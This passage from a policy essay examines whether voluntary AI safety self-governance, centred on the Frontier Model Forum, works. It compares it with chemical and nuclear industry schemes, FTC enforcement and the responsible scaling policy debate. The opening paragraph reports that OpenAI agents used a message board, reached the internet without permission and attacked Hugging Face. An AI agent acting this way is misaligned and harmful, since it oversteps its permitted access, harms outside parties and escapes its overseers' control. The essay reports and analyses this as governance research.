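The channel could hardly have prevented the break-in, because news of the warning signs did not spread far enough within OpenAI for its managers to recognise them and warn other companies. An internal team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May, about two weeks after the Forum had recommended voluntary sharing of such early signals. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI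 apparently did not learn that its agents had attacked another company until after Hugging Face's disclosure.

The victim, Hugging Face, is not a Forum member, so it had to investigate a new kind of attack without any information the six companies had shared with one another. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this did not work because it required submitting large volumes of real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used open models to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face special access to its models for defensive work.

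The Forum plans to open the channel to other frontier developers first, so a platform like Hugging Face might have to wait. On 27 July, Hugging Face became a founding member of another group, Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, according to Forkast.

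## What makes companies keep voluntary promises

The Forum's members share warnings and follow its advice only by choice. Safety work takes time and money, and much of the benefit goes to a company's rivals and the public, so each company has a reason to leave the work to others.

### The free-rider problem in numbers

In an illustration with invented figures, two firms can each take a safety step, such as a test that makes an accident less likely. The step costs the firm that takes it 3 and benefits each firm by 2, because an accident at either would discredit both.

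| | Firm B takes the step | Firm B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A takes the step | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A loses 1, B gains 2 |
| Firm A abstains | A gains 2, B loses 1 | Neither gains anything |

A is better off by 1 if it abstains, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both abstain and get nothing, although each would gain 1 if both acted.

A penalty greater than 1 for abstaining solves the problem. Suppose the penalty is 1.5. If the other firm acts, a firm now gets 0.5 by abstaining and 1 by acting. If the other firm abstains, a firm loses 1.5 by abstaining too but only 1 by acting. Both firms therefore act, and neither incurs the penalty.

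The penalty can be a fine, a lost contract or a higher insurance premium, but it has to be likely as well as large. If outsiders notice only one in four cases of abstaining, the penalty must exceed 4 to have the same effect.

Some firms need no penalty because they benefit enough from a step to take it even if no one else does. King and Lenox used this reasoning in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* to explain why a company as large as DuPont would join a voluntary scheme even if smaller chemical firms took advantage of it. They also described two ways a scheme without penalties can fail. Poor performers may join to hide behind its reputation (adverse selection), and members may adopt the rules on paper without following them (a form of moral hazard).

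### Reputation and the chemical industry

A company that breaks a promise may lose the public's trust. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that outsiders often cannot tell firms apart, so one firm's failure harms the whole industry. American chemical companies had this problem in the 1980s. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, after accidents such as the one at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people.

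The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code asked for continuing reductions in waste without specifying how much, so a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent in the results, signed by their chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

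In 2000, King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using the emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, though this estimate relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme had done harm, but more confident that it had not helped. The industry's total toxicity-weighted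 emissions fell by almost half over the same years, so the programme would have looked like a success without the comparison with non-members.

Later research with more data found a worse result for pollution and a better one for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and corrected for firms choosing whether to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample cut their pollution by about 4% a year on average, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of reductions.

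The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a cut of 69.3%. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, still worth $180 million a year in avoided losses.

A likely explanation for the difference is who bears the harm. An explosion destroys a firm's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Firms therefore probably gained more from preventing accidents than they spent on it, but did not gain more from cutting pollution than they spent. If AI companies behave similarly, they will do more voluntarily about break-ins to their own systems than about dangers that mainly affect people outside the company.

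The chemical association made certification by outside auditors compulsory from 2005. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) had found that effective schemes often use third parties to check compliance and rely on the threat of regulation or pressure from campaign groups. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and detected no effect of certification on emissions. Auditors can do little if the rules they check demand procedures instead of results. The Forum's membership criteria also concentrate on procedures, so adding an auditor would not by itself make its members' models safer.

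### Peer review and insurance in the nuclear industry

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant. They recognised that a failure at one plant would affect them all, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO works alongside the NRC, the government agency legally responsible for overseeing nuclear safety.

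INPO sends inspection teams, which include staff from other companies, to each plant and gives the plant a confidential rating. Chief executives must attend a meeting on the results, where those with poorly performing plants have to answer for them, according to the insurance trade publication Claims Journal (2010). If a company does not improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. A plant's rating also affects the price and extent of its insurance, according to a presentation published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

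#### What happened at Peach Bottom

INPO's dealings with Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, are unusually well documented. In January 1988 the Philadelphia Electric Company (1988), which ran the plant, sent the NRC a confidential letter in which INPO's president, Zack Pate, had set out the history:

- **December 1984:** INPO's inspectors found declining performance and told the company's two top executives.
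- **December 1985:** INPO returned earlier than normal and gave the plant its lowest rating.
- **April 1986:** Pate met the two executives privately after an error with the control rods, which regulate a reactor's power.
- **October 1986:** INPO found some improvement and raised the rating by one step.
- **March 1987:** The NRC shut the plant down after reports that operators had been sleeping on shift.
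- **September 1987:** INPO gave the plant its lowest rating again.

INPO identified the trouble more than two years before the shutdown but could not make the company fix it. The NRC also warned the company privately, including at a meeting between its chairman and the company's chief executive in November 1986, but that did not work either. The NRC finally acted on a tip from General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to improve the operators' conduct. The engineers had first gone to the company's managers, without success.

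After the shutdown, the company at first refused to let INPO see the records of its internal investigation. Pate's letter went to a special committee of the company's board, and he asked the company to pass it on to the plant's co-owners, the NRC and its insurer. The insurer already required INPO's reports as a condition of cover, but its access to them since 1984 had not been enough to change how the company ran the plant.

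King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A company that resisted pressure from its peers still could not ignore an agency with the power to close its plant. By 2000, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had twice used that power indirectly by showing its own assessments to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

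#### How well INPO works

*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the United States has not had a nuclear accident since INPO's founding. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, called INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member of INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members as they did in the chemical industry. It is therefore hard to tell how much of this safety record is due to INPO and how much to the NRC.

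Conditions also favoured INPO. Rees noted that it had few members and that government regulation limited competition between them. Safety also made financial sense for those members. INPO estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, and 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked its work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. INPO's members were like the firm in the illustration for which the step is worth more than it costs.

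New entrants weaken the system. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, thought it too early to commit fully without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. The NRC also plans to inspect existing plants less often, which Nieh has justified partly by the strength of the industry's own safety culture. But the regulator's oversight may be one reason the voluntary system works, so reducing it could weaken that system.

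The Forum has few of INPO's advantages. Its membership is small, but its members compete fiercely. It does not inspect or rate them, so insurers have no inspection reports to request. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in a process that resembled peer review, but neither company could require the other to fix the problems it found.

### Customers

Customers can punish a company by leaving, but only for failings they can see and care about. King and Lenox warned that an industry scheme can act as a "smoke screen", because firms that would otherwise behave differently all display the same membership. A buyer who knows only that six AI companies belong to the Forum cannot tell which of them tests its models best.

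Published grades give buyers a little more information. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the Future of Life Institute's latest grades as a reason to ask about suppliers' governance, but warned that they do not certify that a particular model is safe. A deeper problem is that the worst risks fall largely on people who are not customers. A business that buys a programming assistant will notice if it writes bad code, but probably not if it could also help someone make a pathogen. Customers are therefore a better check on reliability than on the extreme risks that the companies founded the Forum to address.

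### Consumer-protection law

A voluntary promise can become legally enforceable once a company makes it publicly. The FTC enforces a US ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. For example, if a company advertises that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release and then skips the tests, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive even if no law requires the tests.

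The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception under this law, but it can obtain an order and impose fines if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The eventual fine can therefore be very large, but AI can change a great deal in seven years.

Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported on 30 September that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed. The agency then sent each company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that lets it gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, first reported the demands on 15 October.

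Each demand ran to more than 50 pages, according to a source's account summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Together, these would let it compare what the companies told the public with what they did. It also planned to send demands to other AI organisations and to question executives. Later in October, it demanded testimony from people at Anthropic.

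The investigation does not mean that either company broke the law. The FTC has not published the demands, so it is unclear whether the agency is pursuing any particular safety promise. Many promises are worded so loosely that the FTC would find them hard to enforce, and a company can lawfully abandon a promise by announcing the change before it acts.

The law also exposes a company that makes precise promises to more risk than one that makes vague promises or none. If the FTC punished only broken promises, lawyers would have good reason to tell their companies to promise less. The FTC's power over unfair practices avoids this problem because it does not depend on a promise, but the agency must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. That is difficult when the danger is a rare catastrophe that hasn't happened.

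### How companies kept the White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked the promises made by 16 companies, including the Forum's founders, which signed in 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company paid outsiders to report weaknesses. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

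The average score was 53.3%. All six members of the Forum scored higher than every other company.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon | 66.7% |
| Meta | 66.7% |
| Average of the ten companies outside the Forum | 40.7% |
| Apple (the lowest) | 13.3% |

In the chemical industry, the dirtier firms had joined the scheme, but the Forum seems to have attracted companies that were already doing and publishing more, as one would expect of a group that checks applicants' safety records. Membership itself explains little of the gap of about 34 percentage points between members' and non-members' scores. It helped companies earn a point for sharing information about risks, but one point out of 30 adds only 3.3 percentage points. Inflection, which made its promises on the same day as the Forum's members but never joined,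 scored 36.7%.

Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92.2%, but many got full marks because they didn't make such products. Among the eight that did, the average was still 83.9%. All 16 reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attributed to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for all the risks the White House listed, and only they had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government.

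Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with eleven scoring zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the companies' individual scores. Secrecy probably explains part of this result, since companies have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights and good security reasons not to describe how they do it.

The same problem affects the whole study, since a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish such evidence. The scores therefore measure what outsiders can verify, which is also what matters for reputation, customers and the FTC. They are almost two years old and predate the Forum's information-sharing agreement.

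### How companies kept the Seoul promises

Companies made more demanding promises in Seoul in May 2024. Besides publishing a framework, signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, if they could not keep a model's risks below them, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The number of signatories grew from 16 to 20, but eight of the 20 had not published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI). Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none in June 2026.

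The other 12 at least published a framework, which was the simplest part of the promise. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), over half of the frameworks that companies had published or announced by November 2025 dated from that year, so the Seoul promise may have prompted some of them. It probably helped that publication is easy to check.

Checking whether companies follow their frameworks is much harder. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks, drawing on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies scored poorly, though Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that this may be natural in such a young field. They found many commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what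 a company would do or determine whether it had kept its word.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most recent broad assessment. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a company survey up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The panel did not grade Amazon or Microsoft, so the index covers only four of the Forum's six members. The grades are expert judgements, and each panellist could choose how to weigh the evidence.

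The panel's specific criticisms are more useful than the grades because the companies could act on them:

- OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group.
- Google DeepMind has not made clear which internal body could stop a release independently of its executives.
- xAI has no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a decision about release.
- Meta has a reasonable whistleblowing policy but undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

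The last of these matters more than it might seem, because the regulator learned about the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom from people inside the plant.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Several companies' frameworks allow them to relax their commitments if their rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

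Google DeepMind's clause is looser. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company wrote that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It reasoned that safeguards do much less good for society if only some companies use them.

Anthropic's 2024 policy already let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic argued that its own model would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to publicly acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

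#### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 it had promised to pause training if its safeguards were not ready for what a model could do. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves many of the strictest safeguards into the second group. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it is leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

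Anthropic also added promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. These promises make it easier for outsiders to see what the company is doing, but they don't require it to stop.

Anthropic gave four reasons. Tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. The US government had not passed the rules that Anthropic had hoped its example would encourage. One company could not reach the highest levels of security alone. And if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

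The Future of Life Institute's panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and it urged Anthropic to reverse the change. One panellist, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, accused companies of planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

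#### Are conditional promises worth anything?

Russell's description is too harsh for OpenAI's clause, which rules out an adjustment that would meaningfully add to the risk. But the Seoul promise made no exception for rivals' behavior. A company that continued because its rivals were continuing would have trouble reconciling that with the promise, unless it also changed its thresholds, which it is free to do.

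The companies' central argument is correct but incomplete. In the illustration, a firm that acts alone loses 1. A conditional promise can even help, because it gives the other firm a reason to act. If A acts only as long as B does, B can no longer gain 2 by abstaining while A acts. B gets 1 if both act and nothing if neither does, so it should act.

This works only if each firm can see what the others are doing. It also becomes more fragile with more firms, since a single careless developer could release all the others from their promises. The failing grades for xAI and DeepSeek suggest that some developers would give the others an excuse to abandon their promises. A company that wants to release a model has an incentive to see its rivals as careless, and under these clauses it judges their conduct for itself. The Forum cannot settle disputes over those judgments, because it does not inspect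 its members and the developers with the lowest grades do not belong to it.

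## Whether self-governance leads to statute or heads it off

The companies that signed the White House commitments promised to keep them until binding rules on much the same subjects took effect. By 2026 several of them had loosened their own frameworks, partly because nothing restrained less careful rivals. A statute would bind those rivals too, so it matters whether voluntary schemes make one more likely.

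Opinion divides roughly four ways. Some people see self-governance as a first step towards law. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has argued that companies should set the limits because officials know too little to do it. Critics such as the linguist Emily Bender see self-governance as an attempt to avoid regulation. Jeremy Howard, a programmer and teacher of machine learning, worries that strict laws on frontier models could leave the technology in the hands of a few large companies.

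### A first step towards law

Anderljung and colleagues made the fullest case for the first view in *Frontier AI Regulation*, published the month the Forum launched. Its argument that companies need binding rules came partly from people close to the Forum. The 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not commit their employers and did not each endorse every claim. They thanked Chris Meserole, who later became the Forum's director, and Jack Clark and Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, two of the Forum's first board members.

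One view is that self-governance leads to statute in stages. Companies try out safety practices with academics and civil society groups, and the practices that work become national and international standards. Legislators then make the standards compulsory and give an agency the power to check compliance. The European Union has regulated product safety in this way since the 1980s. Its laws state a general requirement, such as that a product be "sufficiently robust", and technical standards spell out what that means. On this view, legislators who skip the voluntary stage will have nothing precise to require.

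Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation alone would probably be insufficient, even for the best models of 2023. They wanted an agency that could name offenders, fine them and, in extreme cases, keep them out of the market. For sufficiently dangerous models, a government could also require a licence before release, and perhaps before training, since thieves can steal an unreleased model. They considered licences too burdensome for the models of the time.

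Paul Scharre, the director of studies at CNAS, took a similar view of the White House commitments. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), he called them a "valuable first step" that had to lead to binding regulation. He saw a major gap in the promise about model weights because it let companies publish the weights whenever they chose. Meta had released Llama 2 the week before, and an uncensored version appeared online within a day. His colleague Tim Fist wanted companies to be able to prove that they had kept their promises.

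This position is weakest in the last steps of the sequence, because nothing in a voluntary scheme obliges legislators to act. Anderljung and colleagues also warned that premature rules could lock immature methods into law and burden safety research. The warning is reasonable, but opponents of any bill can keep using it to argue that the methods aren't ready. The Forum was still publishing "preliminary" taxonomies of biological safeguards in 2025.

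### Leaving the limits to the companies

In April 2023, Schmidt said that a government response would be "clumsy" because so few people in government understood the technology, and that he favoured letting the industry try first, according to Fortune (2023). He was blunter on NBC's *Meet the Press* in May, saying that nobody in government "could get it right" and that he would rather have the current companies "define reasonable boundaries", according to Futurism.

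Hetzner (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*, summed up Schmidt's position as advice to leave regulation to Big Tech. Schmidt's own words were narrower. He objected to "premature" regulation, which he expected to be too restrictive, and asked the key players to agree not to race to the bottom. He also wanted international agreement on guardrails against the worst behaviour. He said the government could put a regulatory structure around the limits once the industry had got them roughly right. He therefore disagreed with Scharre less about whether there should be law than about who should write the rules first. He did not say how anyone would know when it was time for law.

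The companies know more than officials about what their models can do, but that knowledge does not settle how much risk the public should bear. The Forum itself has written that this decision needs public debate. Governments can also narrow the knowledge gap through the disclosure rules, audits, whistleblower protection and spending on expert staff that Anderljung and colleagues suggested. Schmidt's alternative has problems too, since rivals who agree not to race have a reason to cheat, and a broad agreement might break antitrust law.

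His argument also depends on the companies giving a fair account of what they know. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for advice to dominant technology companies, which have an interest in the outcome. The article uses this to warn against hasty legislation, since a law written on the industry's advice may end up serving the industry. That is a fair reason for officials to find other advisers, but a poor reason to prefer industry rules, which the industry controls from the start.

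*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a newer case against a central regulator, based on incentives instead of ignorance. AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers, media companies and many others, who could press a regulator to hold the technology back. The paper adds that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, preferring to exploit existing rules.

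The first point is persuasive, though conflicting interests can also check one another. The second looks weaker for frontier AI. OpenAI's chief executive proposed licences for the most powerful models in 2023, when his company led the field, and the Trump administration in 2026 saw Anthropic's request for an antitrust exemption as an attempt to shut out competitors.

### Heading law off

On the day the Forum launched, Bender, of the University of Washington, called the companies' reassurances "an attempt to avoid regulation" in a Financial Times report that ran elsewhere as *Major AI companies form group to research, keep control of AI* (2023). She doubted that the companies could regulate themselves and wanted rules from a government that represents the public. She also thought that fear of machines taking over distracted people from data theft, surveillance and the spread of insecure gig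 work.

Other critics partly agreed. Andrew Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, told the Guardian that governments had ceded leadership in AI to the private sector and that the technology needed independent oversight. Five days earlier, Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, had made a related point about the White House commitments. She expected a wider public debate to raise issues that companies would never voluntarily address, because doing so would hurt their business models. Futurism called the Forum "mostly symbolic" without government enforcement.

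The timing fits Bender's account. American and European legislators were expecting to push for binding rules that autumn, according to KTVZ's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announce industry group to promote safe AI*. But a company preparing for a law might also have acted in July, and the chief executives of two founding companies had asked senators for stronger measures than the Forum offered. Outsiders can't settle what the companies intended, and a scheme can delay a law even if its founders sincerely want one.

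Her point about distraction is easier to test. The Financial Times noted at the launch that the Forum would probably concentrate on much more powerful future models rather than the copyright and privacy questions regulators already faced. The Forum has since narrowed its scope to large threats to public safety and security, so she was right about the Forum's own agenda. It is less clear whether this drew legislators away from other harms. Anderljung and colleagues wanted frontier rules to supplement urgent action on existing harms, and a legislature can pursue both, although its time is limited.

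By 2026 some of the requests for government action came from inside the companies. Fortune (2026) reported in July that staff of rival developers had jointly asked Washington to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, found it striking that people from such bitter competitors agreed. The statement did not ask any company to slow down at that point, and employees do not decide what their companies lobby for. Still, the statement is evidence against the idea that the whole industry wants no government involvement.

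### How a voluntary step can stop a campaign

Companies can prevent a law through voluntary restraint, without lobbying against it. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) explained how, drawing on economists' long-standing study of how a firm deters a new competitor from entering its market. They treated politics as the market and consumers as the possible entrant. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so firms can keep consumers out of politics by giving them part of what they want.

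To illustrate the effect with invented figures, each unit of safety is worth 10 to the public, and a law would bring 10 units, worth 100. A campaign for the law costs the public 20 and succeeds half the time. If firms do nothing voluntarily, campaigning has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30, compared with 0 for not campaigning, so the public campaigns.

Now suppose firms volunteer some safety first. The law's 10 units replace the voluntary ones if the campaign succeeds, and the public keeps the voluntary ones if it fails.

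| Units the firms volunteer | Public's gain without a campaign | Public's expected gain with a campaign | Does campaigning pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | Yes |
| 3 | 30 | 45 | Yes |
| 6 | 60 | 60 | No |

At 6 units the motive to campaign disappears. The firms also benefit if later units cost more than the first ones. If 6 units cost them 18 in total and 10 units cost them 50, an even chance of the law would cost them 25 on average. Volunteering 6 units therefore saves them 7, and they have no reason to offer more.

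The public gets 60, compared with the 30 it could expect from campaigning against firms that did nothing. It gets less than the 100 a law would have brought, but it avoids the cost and risk of campaigning. In this example, heading off the law leaves both the public and the firms better off.

That result depends on the firms delivering what they promise. If they promise 6 units and deliver 3, a public that believes them doesn't campaign and gets 30, the same as it would expect from campaigning against inactive firms. Had it known the truth, it would have campaigned and expected 45. If the firms deliver less than 3 units, the public would have done better had they never promised anything.

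The amount that firms must offer depends on the threat they face. If a campaign cost 40 instead of 20, or had only a one in four chance of success, 2 units would be enough to stop it. Money spent on defeating regulation reduces the amount firms must offer by making campaigns more expensive or less likely to succeed. A company can therefore gain by supporting both voluntary standards and a political fund against regulation.

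#### Evidence from environmental policy

Evidence on toxic chemical releases in the United States supports the mechanism. Maxwell and colleagues used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases when the threat grew. This fits the illustration, in which firms offer more as a campaign becomes cheaper or more likely to succeed.

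In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments to see how voters, activists and government officials reacted to firms' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

The reaction of officials and activists is more worrying than that of voters, because one would expect them to know better how little a modest programme requires. But the experiments concerned pollution, not AI, and how someone responds in an experiment does not show how they would act during a real legislative fight. The Forum has also never included the whole industry, but its six members are prominent enough that an inattentive official could think it does.

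### Which assumptions fail for AI

The most important assumption is that the public can see how much safety it is getting. With AI it mostly cannot, since ratings of how well companies kept the White House promises measure only what the companies made public. People living near a chemical plant can look up its reported emissions, but nobody outside an AI company can count the dangerous requests that its safeguards failed to stop. It is therefore a serious possibility that AI firms would promise 6 units of safety and deliver 3, and the public might not find out until after an accident.

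The illustration also assumes that firms keep delivering once the threat of a law is gone. A company can quickly rewrite its framework after campaigners have stopped pushing for a law, and the campaigners cannot easily start again. Four leading developers have already weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. If firms delivered 6 units for one year and 2 afterwards, the bargain would leave the public worse off within a few years.

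The assumption that every unit has equal value is also poor. Pollution tends to add up, so a factory that emits half as much usually does less harm, but a dangerous AI ability may need to escape only once. If five developers guard it well and a sixth publishes it for anyone to download, the five provide much less than five-sixths of the protection. This weakens the case for a voluntary scheme among a few careful companies, and also for a purely national law, which would not bind the sixth developer if it were abroad.

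The illustration also takes the quality of the law for granted, whereas Schmidt in effect argued that officials in 2023 would have written a bad one. If the law could have brought only 4 units, a campaign with an even chance of success would have been worth 0.5 × 40 − 20 = 0, and the public would have had no reason to campaign even against firms that did nothing. Schmidt and Bender therefore disagree partly about how good a law the government could write, which can change as officials learn.

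On Scharre's view, voluntary action can also affect a law's chances of passing, an effect the calculations so far have left out. Standards that companies have tried out may make a bill easier to write and defend. Suppose the firms volunteer 6 units, and what legislators learn from them raises a campaign's chance of success from 50% to 80%. Campaigning is then worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 − 20 = 72, compared with 60 for not campaigning, so the same 6 units that headed off the law before now help to bring it about.

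Whether a voluntary scheme leads to a statute therefore depends on whether it does more to satisfy the public or to help those campaigning for one. Public, precise standards that an outsider could check should help campaigners most. Confidential exchanges between companies can make the public feel safer while giving legislators nothing to copy. The Forum does both, publishing its technical papers but keeping its members' warnings private.

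### The dispute over responsible scaling policies

In autumn 2023, people who all feared a catastrophe from AI argued over whether self-governance would lead to legislation or head it off. The argument was about the first frontier AI frameworks, which their inventors called responsible scaling policies. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR presented them as a first step that companies could take themselves, and said it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

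Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre where METR began, had helped refine the idea of responsible scaling policies. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he wrote that voluntary policies could not replace regulation, because some companies would not adopt them, nobody would oversee them properly, and the public should demand more safety than companies would offer. But he expected them to make effective regulation more likely by showing legislators what companies already did, making serious precautions look normal, and building up the procedures that a regulator would later need. He would have had "significant reservations" about the policies if he had thought they made effective regulation less likely.

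Christiano acknowledged he was no expert in politics. He relied partly on conversations with people who knew more about policy, and on his impression that the likely alternative was less action. Other defenders had closer ties to the companies. Evan Hubinger, who defended the policies in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. Holden Karnofsky, who had spent months encouraging companies to adopt such policies, disclosed in *We're not ready* that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. These ties don't refute the argument, but they give readers a reason to look for independent support.

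#### Numbers for acceptable risk

The most detailed attack was *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023), by a writer who posts as simeon_c and had worked on AI standards in European and international bodies. Simeon_c argued that in most dangerous industries, a company first decides how much risk is acceptable and then shows that its activity stays below that level. US regulators, for example, expect a reactor design to suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years. The AI policies named dangerous abilities but gave no probability of harm, so nobody could say whether a company that followed its policy was safe enough.

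The usual reply is that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities for AI, which is the reason the Forum gave in 2025 for preferring capability thresholds. simeon_c answered that nuclear accidents were also rare and poorly understood in the 1970s, and that the industry became better at estimating their likelihood by repeatedly trying. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because engineers understood how a reactor worked far better than anyone understands a large AI model. The public would still learn more from a rough published estimate than from a threshold whose meaning each company judges for itself.

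simeon_c also objected to what critics called a white knight clause, which let a careful company carry on if it thought a reckless rival would otherwise get ahead. Later versions of several companies' frameworks have given this objection more weight. And defenders of the policies had offered no evidence that such frameworks improve substantially within a few years, although their case depended on it. The record since then is mixed. More companies have frameworks and they contain more detail, but some of the strictest promises have gone.

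As a remedy, simeon_c proposed renaming the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments". Each policy would link to the rules its authors thought sufficient and warn governments not to adopt the policy itself as law. This would have made the policies less misleading with almost no burden on the companies. Christiano accepted part of the criticism. He thought that a company imposing even a 1% risk of human extinction could hardly call itself responsible, and that the name might have to change.

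#### Whether political influence runs out

One commenter on Christiano's post thought the policies would encourage regulatory capture, in which a company invents its own lenient method of managing risk, ignores stricter existing methods, and lobbies governments to make its own method the legal standard. The public would feel protected while the company avoided real accountability. Self-governance would then lead to a law that requires little of companies, rather than prevent one.

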